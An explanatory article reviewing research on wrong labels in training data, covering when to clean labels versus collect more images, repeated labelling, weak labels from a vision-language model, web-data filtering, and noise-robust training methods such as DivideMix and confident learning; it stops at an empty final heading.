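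Research on language models mostly supports a fixed exchange rate between noisy and clean data, though it studies damaged text rather than wrong class labels. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs. Adding independent random noise to either side of the pairs hardly changed the scaling law's exponent, so a constant multiple of extra data could make up for the noise. But using text that another model had translated made the exponent significantly worse. A model's mistakes are consistent, so this may be the same distinction between scattered and systematic errors that matters for images.

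*Scaling Laws Revisited* builds a fixed exchange rate into its formula. For a model of a given size, the loss is a constant plus

B / (D<sup>β</sup> · Q<sup>γ</sup>),

where D is the amount of text, Q is the share of examples left undamaged, and B, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. The effective amount of data is therefore D · Q<sup>γ/β</sup>. For translation, β was about 0.25 and γ about 0.17, so damaging 20% of the examples was like losing 14% of them. For ordinary language modelling both exponents were about 0.40, and damaging 20% was like losing 20%. The paper treats γ alone as the exponent of the effective data and concludes that both kinds of model are more robust than this, but that doesn't follow from its own formula.

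Damaged text was therefore no worse than missing text, unlike mislabelled images, which are worse than missing ones. The researchers replaced only half the words in each damaged example, so the model could still learn something from the rest. They also used only three dataset sizes for each task, which is a weak test of whether the slope changes. The plant and CIFAR-100 results are more relevant to image classifiers in standard training, and it would be risky to assume that an exchange rate measured on a small dataset will hold on a large one.

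### Errors that do not average out

These formulas require correct labels to outnumber each kind of wrong label among similar pictures, but the chance of an error can vary from picture to picture. Suppose picture x is mislabelled with probability η(x), which never exceeds a maximum η<sub>max</sub> below 50%. With two classes, each mistake a classifier makes on x adds 1 − 2η(x) to its expected disagreements with the labels, compared with a perfect classifier. That is at least 1 − 2η<sub>max</sub>, so the data needed grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2η<sub>max</sub>)². A dataset with an average noise rate of 10% could still need up to 25 times as many labels if annotators mislabel 40% of the blurred pictures.

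Even a hostile annotator does limited harm under this condition. Diochnos considers an adversary who gets a chance to change each label with probability η and can choose which chances to use. If the list of classifiers includes a perfect one, learning needs no more labels than it would with random errors, because the adversary gets too few chances to make wrong labels the majority for any kind of picture.

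An adversary who can also replace the pictures can do far more damage, because they can concentrate the wrong labels on one kind of picture. Suppose wolves make up 5% of all pictures. An adversary who controls 4.8% of the examples can fill them with extra wolves labelled "dog", making "dog" and "wolf" equally common labels for wolves. No amount of data will then show which label is right. Diochnos uses a similar argument to prove a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li: no algorithm can guarantee a true error rate below ε if the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples.

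Ordinary annotators can cause the same problem by accident, for example by labelling most dog-like wolves as dogs. The factor 1 − 2η(x) is then negative for those pictures, and each additional label makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

The information formula can go wrong even when most labels are correct. Suppose the mislabelled images from each class all get the same wrong label, and no two classes share that wrong label. Each label then leaves only two possible true classes, so λ rises to 1 − H(η)/log K. With 12 classes and 20% noise, that is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for symmetric noise. The formula therefore predicts that concentrated errors do less harm than scattered ones.

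Khan and Misri found the opposite. When they replaced 20% of the labels with the option their network most easily confused with the right one, the value of a label was 0.16, less than half the 0.39 for symmetric noise. Training can use the information in these labels only if it accounts for which classes the annotators confuse, and standard training does not. The experiment may exaggerate the difference a little, because the researchers chose the confusable options based on the network's answers to test questions.

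When errors are correlated between pictures, Xu and colleagues multiply λ by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.5, a noisy label is worth half as much as it would be based on the noise rate alone. This discount still assumes that more data can overcome the errors, so they add a separate term for the limit that a consistently wrong labeller puts on accuracy.

In experiments with labels from the vision-language model BiomedCLIP, the noise rate was a poor predictor of how useful the labels were for training. On tissue samples and skin images, BiomedCLIP's labels produced clearly worse classifiers than labels with the same share of random errors. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, BiomedCLIP's labels produced slightly better classifiers, apparently because its rough division of scans into normal and abnormal carried some information about many findings at once.

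## When is it better to clean labels than to collect more images?

Cleaning labels is better when the mistakes are systematic, when new images are expensive, or when training already repeats the available images many times. Collecting more images is better when they cost almost nothing and their label errors are scattered. In one experiment, training on a set with about half of its labels wrong gave higher accuracy than training on a clean set roughly an eighth of its size. In another, adding 50,000 AI-generated labels to 5,000 expert labels made a medical classifier much worse.

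Suppose errors are scattered and each noisy label is worth v clean ones. Buying another image with a noisy label then adds v to the effective sample size, while paying an expert to check an existing label adds 1 − v on average. If the two cost the same, checking is better when v is below ½. In the 2016 ImageNet comparison, v was 0.76 at a noise rate of 10% and 0.38 at 32%, so a check was worth about a third of a new image at the lower rate and 1.6 new images at the higher one. For the CIFAR-100 networks, which had more time to memorise wrong labels, v was only 0.31 at a noise rate of 20%, so a check was worth 2.2 new images.

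The calculation depends on three assumptions, the last of which fails most often: the expert is always right, new labels are as noisy as the old ones, and more data can average out the errors.

### Replacing one clean image with ten noisy ones

The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for pictures using words such as "puppy" and "pekingese", and experts then picked out the correct ones. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, went back to the raw search results and removed pictures that resembled test images. This left 426,500 candidates, about half of them wrongly labelled. Many of the mislabelled pictures belonged to none of the ten classes. A search for "tomcat", for example, returned fighter jets and web-server software as well as cats.

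They then replaced a growing share of the 50,000 clean images with candidates, about half of which were correctly labelled. As the share grew, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell when one candidate replaced each clean image, but rose when ten did, even though the noise rate was also rising. According to the sample-size formulas, with ten classes and half the labels wrong, ten noisy labels are worth about two clean ones even with symmetric errors. Web noise is often milder than symmetric noise.

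Six network designs trained on all the candidates scored 5 to 8 points higher than the same designs trained on the clean set. ResNet-18, for example, improved from 85.2% to 92.2%. These gains overstate the benefit of using all the candidates, because the networks trained on the clean set were not very good. Yilmaz and Heckel cite another group's network, trained on the clean set, that reached 93% on the same test, compared with 94.2% for their own best network. The test set has only 2,000 pictures, so this is a difference of 23 pictures.

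The result also depends on stopping training at the right time. Yilmaz and Heckel report the best accuracy during training, which for ResNet-18 came after about 30 passes through the data. By then the network had fitted almost all of a subset of images known to have clean labels, but only 65% of the whole training set. They suggest using such a subset to decide when to stop, so even this approach needs some clean labels.

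They repeated the comparison with 100 ImageNet classes, training one ResNet-50 on 130,000 images with clean labels and another on 1.45 million images from Flickr. Only 10% to 50% of the Flickr labels were correct, depending on the class, but the model trained on them misclassified 10.6% of test images, compared with 15% for the model trained on clean labels.

Clean images gave better overall results when the researchers added 35 more classes, some of which overlapped with the others. The Flickr-trained network was still better on most classes, but it did extremely badly on a few, such as "ice lolly", which it mostly confused with "ice cream". Searches for the two terms return many of the same pictures, so further searching would not have helped, and someone has to look at the pictures and decide which class each belongs to.

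### Pretraining on hashtags

In the late 2010s, technology companies tested the benefit of using more images on a far larger scale. Google's internal JFT-300M dataset had 300 million images in 18,291 classes, and about 20% of its labels were wrong. Another dataset used Instagram hashtags as labels for 3.5 billion pictures. Researchers pretrained networks on these collections and then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets with better labels.

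*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this work, reports that accuracy on the final task grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining images. Each doubling therefore raised accuracy by about the same amount, so going from 150 to 300 million images helped about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. That is a poor return if every image costs money, but the hashtags used as labels were free. The main expense was computing, as training on the full Instagram set took 336 graphics processors 22 days.

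Even at this scale, when the Instagram researchers replaced half of the hashtags at random, accuracy on the final task fell by 7% to 14%, depending on the number of classes. They also found that pretraining on only the pictures whose hashtags matched the final task's classes worked better than pretraining on all of them, even though this used fewer pictures.

Emam and colleagues conclude that money is generally better spent on more labels for the final task than on cleaning the pretraining labels. They worked at Scale AI, which sells labelling and so could gain from this advice, but the advice also fits the evidence. Pretraining helped mainly when its task resembled the final one, and the survey cites studies in which pretraining on ImageNet did little for object detection or medical images. In those areas, a large collection of general web images cannot replace labels for the task itself.

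### Three labels on one image, or one label on each of three?

A project that pays annotators can also improve its labels by asking several people about the same image. Suppose there are two classes, and each annotator is wrong 18% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is wrong when at least two of them are, which has the probability

3 · 0.18² · 0.82 + 0.18³ ≈ 0.086.

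Voting therefore cuts the noise rate from 18% to 8.6%, but it takes three labels per image. The table compares this with labelling three images once each.

| | One label on each of three images | Majority of three labels on one image |
|---|---|---|
| Labels wrong | 18% | 8.6% |
| Worth in clean labels, by information | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Worth in clean labels, by the classical factor | 1.23 | 0.69 |

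If images are free, labelling three images once each is worth about 1.7 times as much as labelling one image three times and taking the majority label, because repeated labels are often redundant. All three annotators agree in 56% of cases, and the label is then wrong only 1% of the time. In the other 44% they split two to one, and the majority label is wrong 18% of the time, as often as a single label. Recording how the vote split, instead of only the majority label, raises the value of the three repeated labels from 0.58 to 0.65, still well below the 0.96 for three single labels.

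The result changes if images are expensive. Labelling one image three times takes two fewer images than labelling three images once each. By the information formula, it is better value once an image costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a label. By the classical factor, the threshold is about twice the cost of a label. A web photograph costs far less than either threshold, while a tissue sample costs far more.

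The CIFAR-100 results described earlier allow a rough check with real networks. The cost of labelling 50,000 images once would also pay for three labels on each of about 16,700 images. With symmetric noise and a hundred classes, voting would reduce a noise rate of 20% to about 7%, and a rate of 40% to about 26%. When the original noise rate is 20%, interpolating between the measured accuracies gives about 61% for the voted labels, compared with 65.3% for single labels. When it is 40%, the voted labels give about 47%, compared with 52.7%. Single labels give higher accuracy at both noise rates, but the networks trained on fewer images also took fewer training steps, which may exaggerate the difference.

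### Experiments on repeated labelling

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested the same choice on 12 tabular datasets, not images, using simulated annotators and a decision tree classifier. It assumed at first that unlabelled examples were free. On a dataset of mushroom descriptions, labelling new examples worked better than relabelling old ones when 20% of labels were wrong and there were 50 examples to begin with. Relabelling worked better when 40% were wrong and there were 100 examples to begin with.

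The result at 40% conflicts with the information formula, which implies that when errors are independent, labels on separate examples always carry at least as much information as repeated labels on the same examples. But the decision tree evidently did not use all the information in its labels, and neither do neural networks that memorise wrong labels, so repeated labelling can work better in practice than the formula suggests.

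The researchers next made each unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, again with 40% of labels wrong. For the same money, five labels per example gave better accuracy than one label per example on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied with it on the twelfth.

Choosing which examples to relabel also made a large difference. The best method picked examples for which both the existing votes and the predictions of several models were uncertain. Its accuracy averaged 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every example got extra labels in turn. Relabelling the examples with the most mixed votes improved the labels less in the long run than taking every example in turn, because it spent most of its budget on a small group of examples and never returned to those on which the first few annotators had all made the same mistake. The method in *Minority Reports* (2025) also sets the number of repeat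 labels separately for each item, and adds a model that predicts which assignments will probably produce a bad answer, so that the platform can cancel them.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, argue for labelling each image only once. The usual way to find careless annotators is to check who disagrees with others about the same image, which is impossible with one label per image. Khetan and colleagues instead train a network on the single labels, compare each annotator's labels with the network's predictions, and retrain the network, giving more weight to labels from the reliable annotators.

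For two classes and equally skilled annotators, they derived a limit on the classifier's error that favours one label per image if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. At the 18% error rate used above, one and three labels per image are almost equally good by their formula. In their experiments, their method did best with one label per image even when annotators were much worse. For example, they simulated annotators for CIFAR-10, a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed, so about 72% of labels were wrong. With a fixed total number of labels, their method was still most accurate with one per image, but with the usual way of judging annotators, accuracy improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

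The same was true on ImageNet, where 1.2 million simulated labels were more useful spread over all the images than concentrated on fewer. One annotation per image was also best with a total of 35,000 real annotations from MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which annotators mark which of 80 kinds of object are present.

The MS-COCO experiment also showed a limit of voting. A network trained on the majority vote of nine annotations per image had an F1 score of 0.433. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms.) The researchers' own method raised this to 0.451, but training on the dataset's final annotations gave 0.512. Even nine annotations per image did not make up for the lack of final checking, probably because annotators tend to overlook the same objects.

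Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about labelling each image only once. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) compared many methods on ten real image datasets with several annotations per image, and concluded that one is not enough, partly because several annotations give a better estimate of how opinion divides on an ambiguous image. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) studied the drawing of boxes around objects, and found that repeated annotations did not always help but could be worthwhile when the budget was tight.

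Repeated labelling helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. In CIFAR-10N, the set relabelled by paid workers, a vote among three workers left 9% of labels wrong. It would have left about 6% wrong if the errors had been independent and evenly spread. Correcting the shared mistakes takes an expert.

When a single source labels every image and makes consistent mistakes, adding labels from other annotators who make different mistakes is better than collecting more images, even if the images are free. Suppose the source mislabels every image of certain kinds, 18% of the total. A classifier trained only on this source's labels will repeat its mistakes however many images it sees. But if two other annotators also mislabel 18% of the images, and all three make their mistakes independently, a majority vote reduces the noise rate to 8.6%.

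### When labels from an AI model stop helping

A vision-language model is such a source, because it can label any number of pictures for almost nothing but repeats its mistakes on similar pictures. Xu and colleagues tested how many expert (gold) labels a project needs before adding the model's (weak) labels does more harm than good. Their formula for a classifier's error is

error = a/(n<sub>g</sub> + λn<sub>w</sub>)<sup>b</sup> + s/(1 + c · n<sub>g</sub>)<sup>d</sup> + e,

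where n<sub>g</sub> and n<sub>w</sub> are the numbers of gold and weak labels, λ is the value of a weak label in gold ones, e is the error that no amount of data can remove, and the other letters are constants. The first term is the error from having too few examples, which both kinds of label reduce. The second is the labeller's systematic error, and only gold labels reduce it. If a project has no weak labels, the second term disappears.

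A large supply of weak labels removes most of the first term but brings in the second. It therefore stops helping at about the point where gold labels alone reduce the first term to s, which happens at

n<sub>g</sub> = (a/s)<sup>1/b</sup>.

With a = 1, b = ½ and s = 0.1, this crossover is at 100 gold labels. Halving the systematic error moves it to 400, so a moderately better labeller can stay useful until there are many more gold labels.

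The researchers tested this on three sets of medical images. PatchCamelyon has images of lymph-node tissue with or without cancer, ISIC 2019 has skin images with eight diagnoses, and ChestX-ray14 has chest X-rays that can each have several of 15 labels. BiomedCLIP generated the weak labels. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it, averaged over the conditions. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

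| Gold labels | PatchCamelyon, gold only | With 50,000 weak | ISIC 2019, gold only | With 5,000 weak | ChestX-ray14, gold only | With 5,000 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.584 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.568 | 0.602 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.622 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.656 | 0.604 | 0.539 | 0.620 |
| 250 | – | – | – | – | 0.591 | 0.622 |
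| 500 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.812 | 0.672 | 0.641 | 0.626 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.733 | 0.673 | 0.628 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 | – | – | 0.746 | 0.671 |

Weak labels stopped helping at about 100 gold labels on PatchCamelyon, between 20 and 50 on ISIC 2019, and between 250 and 500 on ChestX-ray14. An expert could label that many images in a few days at most. With more gold labels than this, weak labels lowered the AUC by up to 0.10 on PatchCamelyon, 0.14 on ISIC 2019 and 0.08 on ChestX-ray14. Using a larger network did not help. Six networks with between 8 and 89 million parameters, trained on PatchCamelyon with at most 50 gold labels, all reached peak AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

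Part of the loss arises because the researchers gave every label equal weight, so 5,000 gold labels made up only 9% of the total when mixed with 50,000 weak ones. Giving the gold labels more weight would probably reduce the loss.

The formula also works better as a general description than as a way to estimate its constants. Adding the second term improved the fit in every case tested, but on ISIC 2019 the fitted λ was 1.46 for one network and 3.84 for another, which would make BiomedCLIP's labels worth more than an expert's.

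The clearest evidence that systematic errors are the problem comes from a comparison with random errors. On PatchCamelyon, 50,000 labels with random errors plus 10 gold labels gave an AUC of 0.946, better than 1,000 gold labels alone. BiomedCLIP's labels, at the same noise rate, gave 0.844. It would therefore have been better to keep collecting images if the errors were random, but to pay an expert for clean labels if they were like BiomedCLIP's. On ISIC 2019 with 100 gold labels, the AUC was 0.798 with random errors and 0.605 with BiomedCLIP's.

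On ChestX-ray14 the order reversed. With 100 gold labels, BiomedCLIP's labels gave a score of 0.619, and labels with random errors gave 0.575. Most of the findings are rare, so random errors produce many false positives. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a finding, changing 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 of the 20 correctly marked and wrongly marks about 277 others as showing it. BiomedCLIP's labels were more informative because they roughly separated normal scans from abnormal ones.

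The average crossover on ChestX-ray14 also combines findings that differ widely. Weak labels stopped helping at 250 gold labels for scarring of the lungs and at 5,000 for masses. For pneumonia, they still helped at 5,000, the largest number tested. For the label "no finding", they did harm even with 50 gold labels. The researchers had applied BiomedCLIP's abnormality score to all 15 labels, including the one for healthy patients, so the classifier ranked healthy patients below sick ones on that label. The average AUC still improved, so anyone checking only the average would have missed the problem.

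Xu and colleagues use these results to propose a rule for deciding when to add weak labels to gold ones. They train one classifier on the gold labels alone and another almost entirely on weak labels, then test both on the same validation images with gold labels. Under the rule, the weak labels are added only if the gold-only classifier has the lower AUC. The rule was right in 39 of 42 cases, which covered ISIC 2019 and ChestX-ray14 with different networks, numbers of labels and, on ISIC 2019, a second labelling model. It was right in all 30 cases where weak labels made a statistically clear difference. In the three cases it got wrong, weak labels changed the AUC by at most 0.017.

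The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the answer was obvious in the many cases that were far from the crossover. The rule is also least reliable when there are few gold labels, which is when people are most likely to need it. With only 10 or 20 gold labels on ISIC 2019, one of three repeated runs sometimes gave the opposite advice. A cautious version of the rule adds weak labels only when the two classifiers differ by more than chance could explain. It recommended adding them in 11 of the 42 cases and was right every time.

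Better instructions can make a weak labeller more useful. On ISIC 2019, BiomedCLIP's AUC ranged from 0.539 to 0.671 depending on how its prompts were worded. How much better prompts improve the final classifier is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. With the original prompt and 100 gold labels, weak labels lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.05 in the main experiment but raised it by 0.05 in the prompt experiment.

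Discarding BiomedCLIP's less confident labels, about half of the total on PatchCamelyon, made the classifier slightly worse below the crossover, by 0.005 to 0.007 with 10 or 20 gold labels. Above the crossover, with 50 or more gold labels, it improved the classifier by 0.01 to 0.03. The quantity of labels mattered more than their quality only while the classifier was short of examples.

### Filtering image-text data from the web

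The largest experiments comparing data quality with quantity study the training data for vision-language models. CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with text from the same web page, and text that doesn't describe its image acts like a wrong label. Nobody can check billions of pairs by hand, so developers filter them automatically. They often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each text matches its image, then keep only the highest-scoring pairs.

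*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing filters, built on 12.8 billion image-text pairs. At each of four scales, the network and the length of training were fixed, so that only the choice of pairs could vary. The number of examples used in training equalled the number of pairs available before filtering, so training on all the pairs used each one once, and training on a tenth of them used each about ten times. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet without any training on ImageNet's labels.

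| Pairs available | No filtering | Best 30% by CLIP score | Best 30%, if also similar to ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 128 million | 17.6% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Filtering improved accuracy at every scale. The strictest filter in the table kept about 11% of the pairs, and at the largest scale this subset beat the full set by 6.9 points. Random subsets never beat the full set, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept. At the smallest scale, however, the strictest filter left only 1.4 million pairs and did worse than the looser one.

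Some of the gain on ImageNet comes from choosing pictures that resemble it rather than from cleaning. At the largest scale, the gain averaged 4.2 points across 38 varied tests. Some filters also made the model worse at other tasks. With 1.28 billion image-text pairs, keeping only those whose text mentioned an ImageNet class raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points but lowered the score for matching pictures with captions from 0.419 to 0.352.

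The best amount of filtering also depends on how long training lasts. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, varied the length of training on DataComp's set of 128 million pairs. A filter that kept the best 10% raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points when the network trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. The advantage shrank with longer training, and after about 450 million examples the unfiltered set gave better results. By then the network had trained on each pair in the filtered set about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the unfiltered set.

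To explain this, Goyal and colleagues start from a power-law learning curve, with the avoidable error proportional to n<sup>b</sup> after n examples. For the best tenth of the pairs, b was −0.18, so doubling the number of fresh examples would cut the avoidable error by about 12%. For the fourth-best tenth, b was −0.10, and doubling would cut it by about 7%. They then assume that b shrinks each time the network sees the same pair again:

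b<sub>k+1</sub> = b · (½)<sup>k/τ</sup>,

where k is the number of times the network has already seen the pair and τ is the number of repeats that halves its value. After about four passes, another look at the best pairs taught the network less than a first look at the fourth-best tenth.

The share of pairs worth keeping therefore rises with the training budget. According to Goyal and colleagues' fitted curves, ImageNet accuracy is highest with the best 10% of pairs for budgets of up to 100 million examples, the best 20% from there to 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that. The curves also predicted the results of combined groups of pairs that the researchers had not used to fit them. But the researchers used only one batch size and one pool of data to fit the curves, and they acknowledge that the constants may change in a pool a hundred times larger.

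This loss of accuracy comes from deleting pairs rather than from cleaning itself. Correcting a wrong text would keep the picture in the training set, so the network would repeat the remaining pairs less often. Deleting a pair takes less work than correcting it, but deletion reduces accuracy more as training gets longer.

Recent work has improved the filters and taken repetition into account. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) trained a model to estimate how much each pair would help on real tasks, and limited how often the best pairs could recur. Using only DataComp's 128 million pairs, they reached 40.1% on ImageNet, 1.9 points above the best earlier result and 10 points above the best filter in the table. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering can improve what a model learns from randomly mismatched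 pairs.

A filter can also introduce systematic errors. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that data chosen by an existing model reflects that model's limitations and biases. It instead has a CLIP model repeatedly filter its own training data as the model improves. This removes the dependence on an existing model, but a model that misjudges certain pictures could still keep discarding them.

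Filtering can also remove whole categories of correct data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, collected without quality or language filters to keep it as diverse and multilingual as possible. The filtered version used for comparison had 5 billion pairs, all with English text. That filter would remove a correct caption in Swahili, so the cleaning could harm a model meant to work in many languages more than the noise would.

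## Can better training make up for wrong labels?

Noise-robust training can recover most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels on standard benchmarks, but on some real datasets it recovers little or nothing. With 40% human errors on CIFAR-10, the DivideMix method raises accuracy from 77.7% to 92.6%, about what standard training reaches with clean labels. But on a million clothing photographs labelled from the text of shopping sites, DivideMix does no better than standard training on 50,000 clean labels. Most of these methods have to estimate which labels are wrong, and their estimates are poor for rare classes, difficult pictures and consistent mistakes.

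### Correcting the loss for known confusions

One approach keeps every label and changes the loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from the transition matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities of each label for each true class. In their "forward" correction, the network gives a picture a probability p<sub>i</sub> of belonging to each class i, and the matrix converts these into probabilities of each label. For a picture labelled j, the loss is

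−log Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> · T<sub>ij</sub>.

Suppose annotators label 60% of trucks "automobile" and make no other mistakes. Standard training teaches the network that a truck has a 60% probability of being an automobile, so it gets trucks wrong. With the correction, the probability of the label "automobile" is p<sub>automobile</sub> + 0.6 · p<sub>truck</sub>. To match the labels on trucks, which are 60% "automobile" and 40% "truck", the network has to set p<sub>truck</sub> to 1. It then answers "truck", even though most of the trucks had the wrong label.

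The correction worked almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the true matrix. On CIFAR-100, they gave 60% of the pictures in each class the label of one related class. With these labels, standard training reached 17.1% accuracy and corrected training reached 68.4%. Standard training on clean labels reached 68.5%. Even very common errors can therefore do little harm if they follow a known, consistent pattern.

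Usually nobody knows the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues also estimated it from the noisy data. They trained a network in the standard way and found the picture that it gave the highest probability of being labelled, for example, "dolphin". They assumed that this picture really was a dolphin and used the network's probabilities for it as the dolphin row of the matrix. On CIFAR-100, correction with the estimated matrix gave an accuracy of only 15.9%, slightly worse than no correction.

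The assumption had to fail in that experiment. If 60% of beavers have the label "dolphin" and 60% of dolphins have the label "otter", the pictures most likely to have the label "dolphin" are beavers. The estimate worked better on CIFAR-10, where the researchers mislabelled 60% of the pictures in only five of the ten classes. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 77.6% with the estimated matrix and to 87.6% with the true one.

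### Treating doubtful labels as missing

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discard the labels that look wrong but keep the pictures. Their method relies on the fact that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise individual labels, so mislabelled pictures tend to have higher losses early in training. It works as follows:

1. Two networks with different random starting points train on all the labels for a short time (10 passes through the data on CIFAR-10).
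2. Each network calculates its loss on every training picture. The method fits two bell curves to these losses, one for low values and one for high values, and calculates the probability w that each picture belongs to the low-loss group.
3. Pictures with a w of at least 0.5 usually keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network trains on the division made by the other, which makes it less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.
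4. A picture that kept its label gets a blended target: w times the label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction. For an unlabelled picture, the target is the average prediction of both networks on several altered copies of it.
5. The networks train for one pass on random blends of two pictures and their targets, then return to step 2.

Class-dependent noise can make the second step fail. During the first few passes, the network quickly becomes confident in the wrong labels, so nearly all the losses are close to zero and the two groups overlap. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty for confident predictions during those passes.

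With symmetric noise at a stated rate of 80%, DivideMix ended training with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.1% for standard training, and 59.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.8%. About 72% of the CIFAR-10 labels were actually wrong, because the random replacements could match the true class. DivideMix's final accuracy was within 1.3 points of its peak in every CIFAR test, so it largely prevented the late decline that memorisation causes.

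Identifying wrong labels accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 with a stated noise rate of 20%, just training on blended pairs of pictures raised final accuracy from 82.7% to 92.3%, while the full method reached 95.7%.

### Finding wrong labels and deleting them

Another approach cleans the dataset first and then trains a new network on what remains. The method in *Confident Learning* first splits the training set into four parts. It trains a network on three parts, uses that network to predict the classes of the pictures in the fourth, and repeats this until every picture has a prediction. Each prediction comes from a network that never trained on that picture, so the network cannot have memorised the picture's label.

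The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the pictures labelled as that class. If a picture labelled "fox" has a dog probability at or above the dog threshold, the method counts it as a probable dog. If a picture reaches several thresholds, the method assigns it to the class with the highest probability.

Here is an invented example with eight pictures:

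| Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | Keep |
| Dog | 0.92 | 0.08 | Keep |
| Dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | Keep |
| Dog | 0.48 | 0.52 | Keep (undecided) |
| Fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | Keep |
| Fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Fox | 0.40 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | Delete (probably a dog) |

The dog threshold is the average of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.48, which is 0.80. The fox threshold is 0.55. The last picture has a dog probability of 0.90, above the dog threshold, so the method deletes it. The fourth picture's label also differs from the network's top answer, but its fox probability of 0.52 is below the fox threshold, so the method keeps it. Deleting every picture whose label differed from the network's top answer would have removed both.

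On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, deleting the pictures flagged as mislabelled raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. The method found 91% of the wrong labels, and 78% of the pictures it flagged were mislabelled. By these figures, deletion cut the noise rate from 40% to about 7% but also removed about 5,000 correctly labelled pictures. At a noise rate of 70%, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%, probably because the networks that checked the labels had been trained on mostly wrong ones.

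Real errors are harder to identify. The researchers checked 500 ImageNet pictures that the method had flagged and found a genuine problem with only 58%, even counting pictures that showed several objects or fitted more than one class. Many labels were flagged because of faults in the list of classes. The largest group was 645 pictures labelled "projectile" that the method classed as "missile". Relabelling cannot fully resolve such cases, because a missile is a projectile. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning flags and those people recognise.

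### Recovery on human-labelled CIFAR

Wei and colleagues tested many noise-robust methods on the labels they collected from paid workers, using a ResNet-34 throughout. ELR+ in the table is a two-network version of early-learning regularisation, which encourages a network to keep its early predictions.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10, first label (17%) | CIFAR-10, worst label (40%) | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, single label (40%) |
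|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 55.5% |
| Forward correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.9% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| ELR+ | 95.4% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 76.9% | 71.1% |

DivideMix improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with clean labels, so the fairest baseline is its own accuracy with clean labels. When people had mislabelled 40% of the training images, DivideMix lost 2.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on CIFAR-100, while standard training lost 15.2 and 21.2. DivideMix therefore avoided about four fifths of the loss on CIFAR-10 and almost three quarters on CIFAR-100. Even so, it made about 60% more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than it did with clean labels.

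At lower noise rates, DivideMix removed nearly all of the benefit of extra labelling. Under standard training, a majority vote of three workers gave 2.8 points more accuracy than the first worker's label alone. With DivideMix, the two gave nearly the same accuracy, and both were within half a point of training on clean labels.

DivideMix was also almost as accurate with human labelling errors as with the same errors assigned to random pictures. The difference on the worst CIFAR-10 labels was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for standard training. Forward correction helped much less, probably because a single matrix cannot describe errors that depend on the picture.

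Newer methods are not necessarily better. *Step-E* (Du, 2025) trains a single network and gradually drops the images with the highest losses. On the human-labelled CIFAR-100, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 43.3% to 50.4%, compared with 60.5% for clean labels. It recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, a much smaller share than DivideMix did, although the networks and length of training differed. Dropping the suspect images all at once raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

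### Shop labels and rare classes

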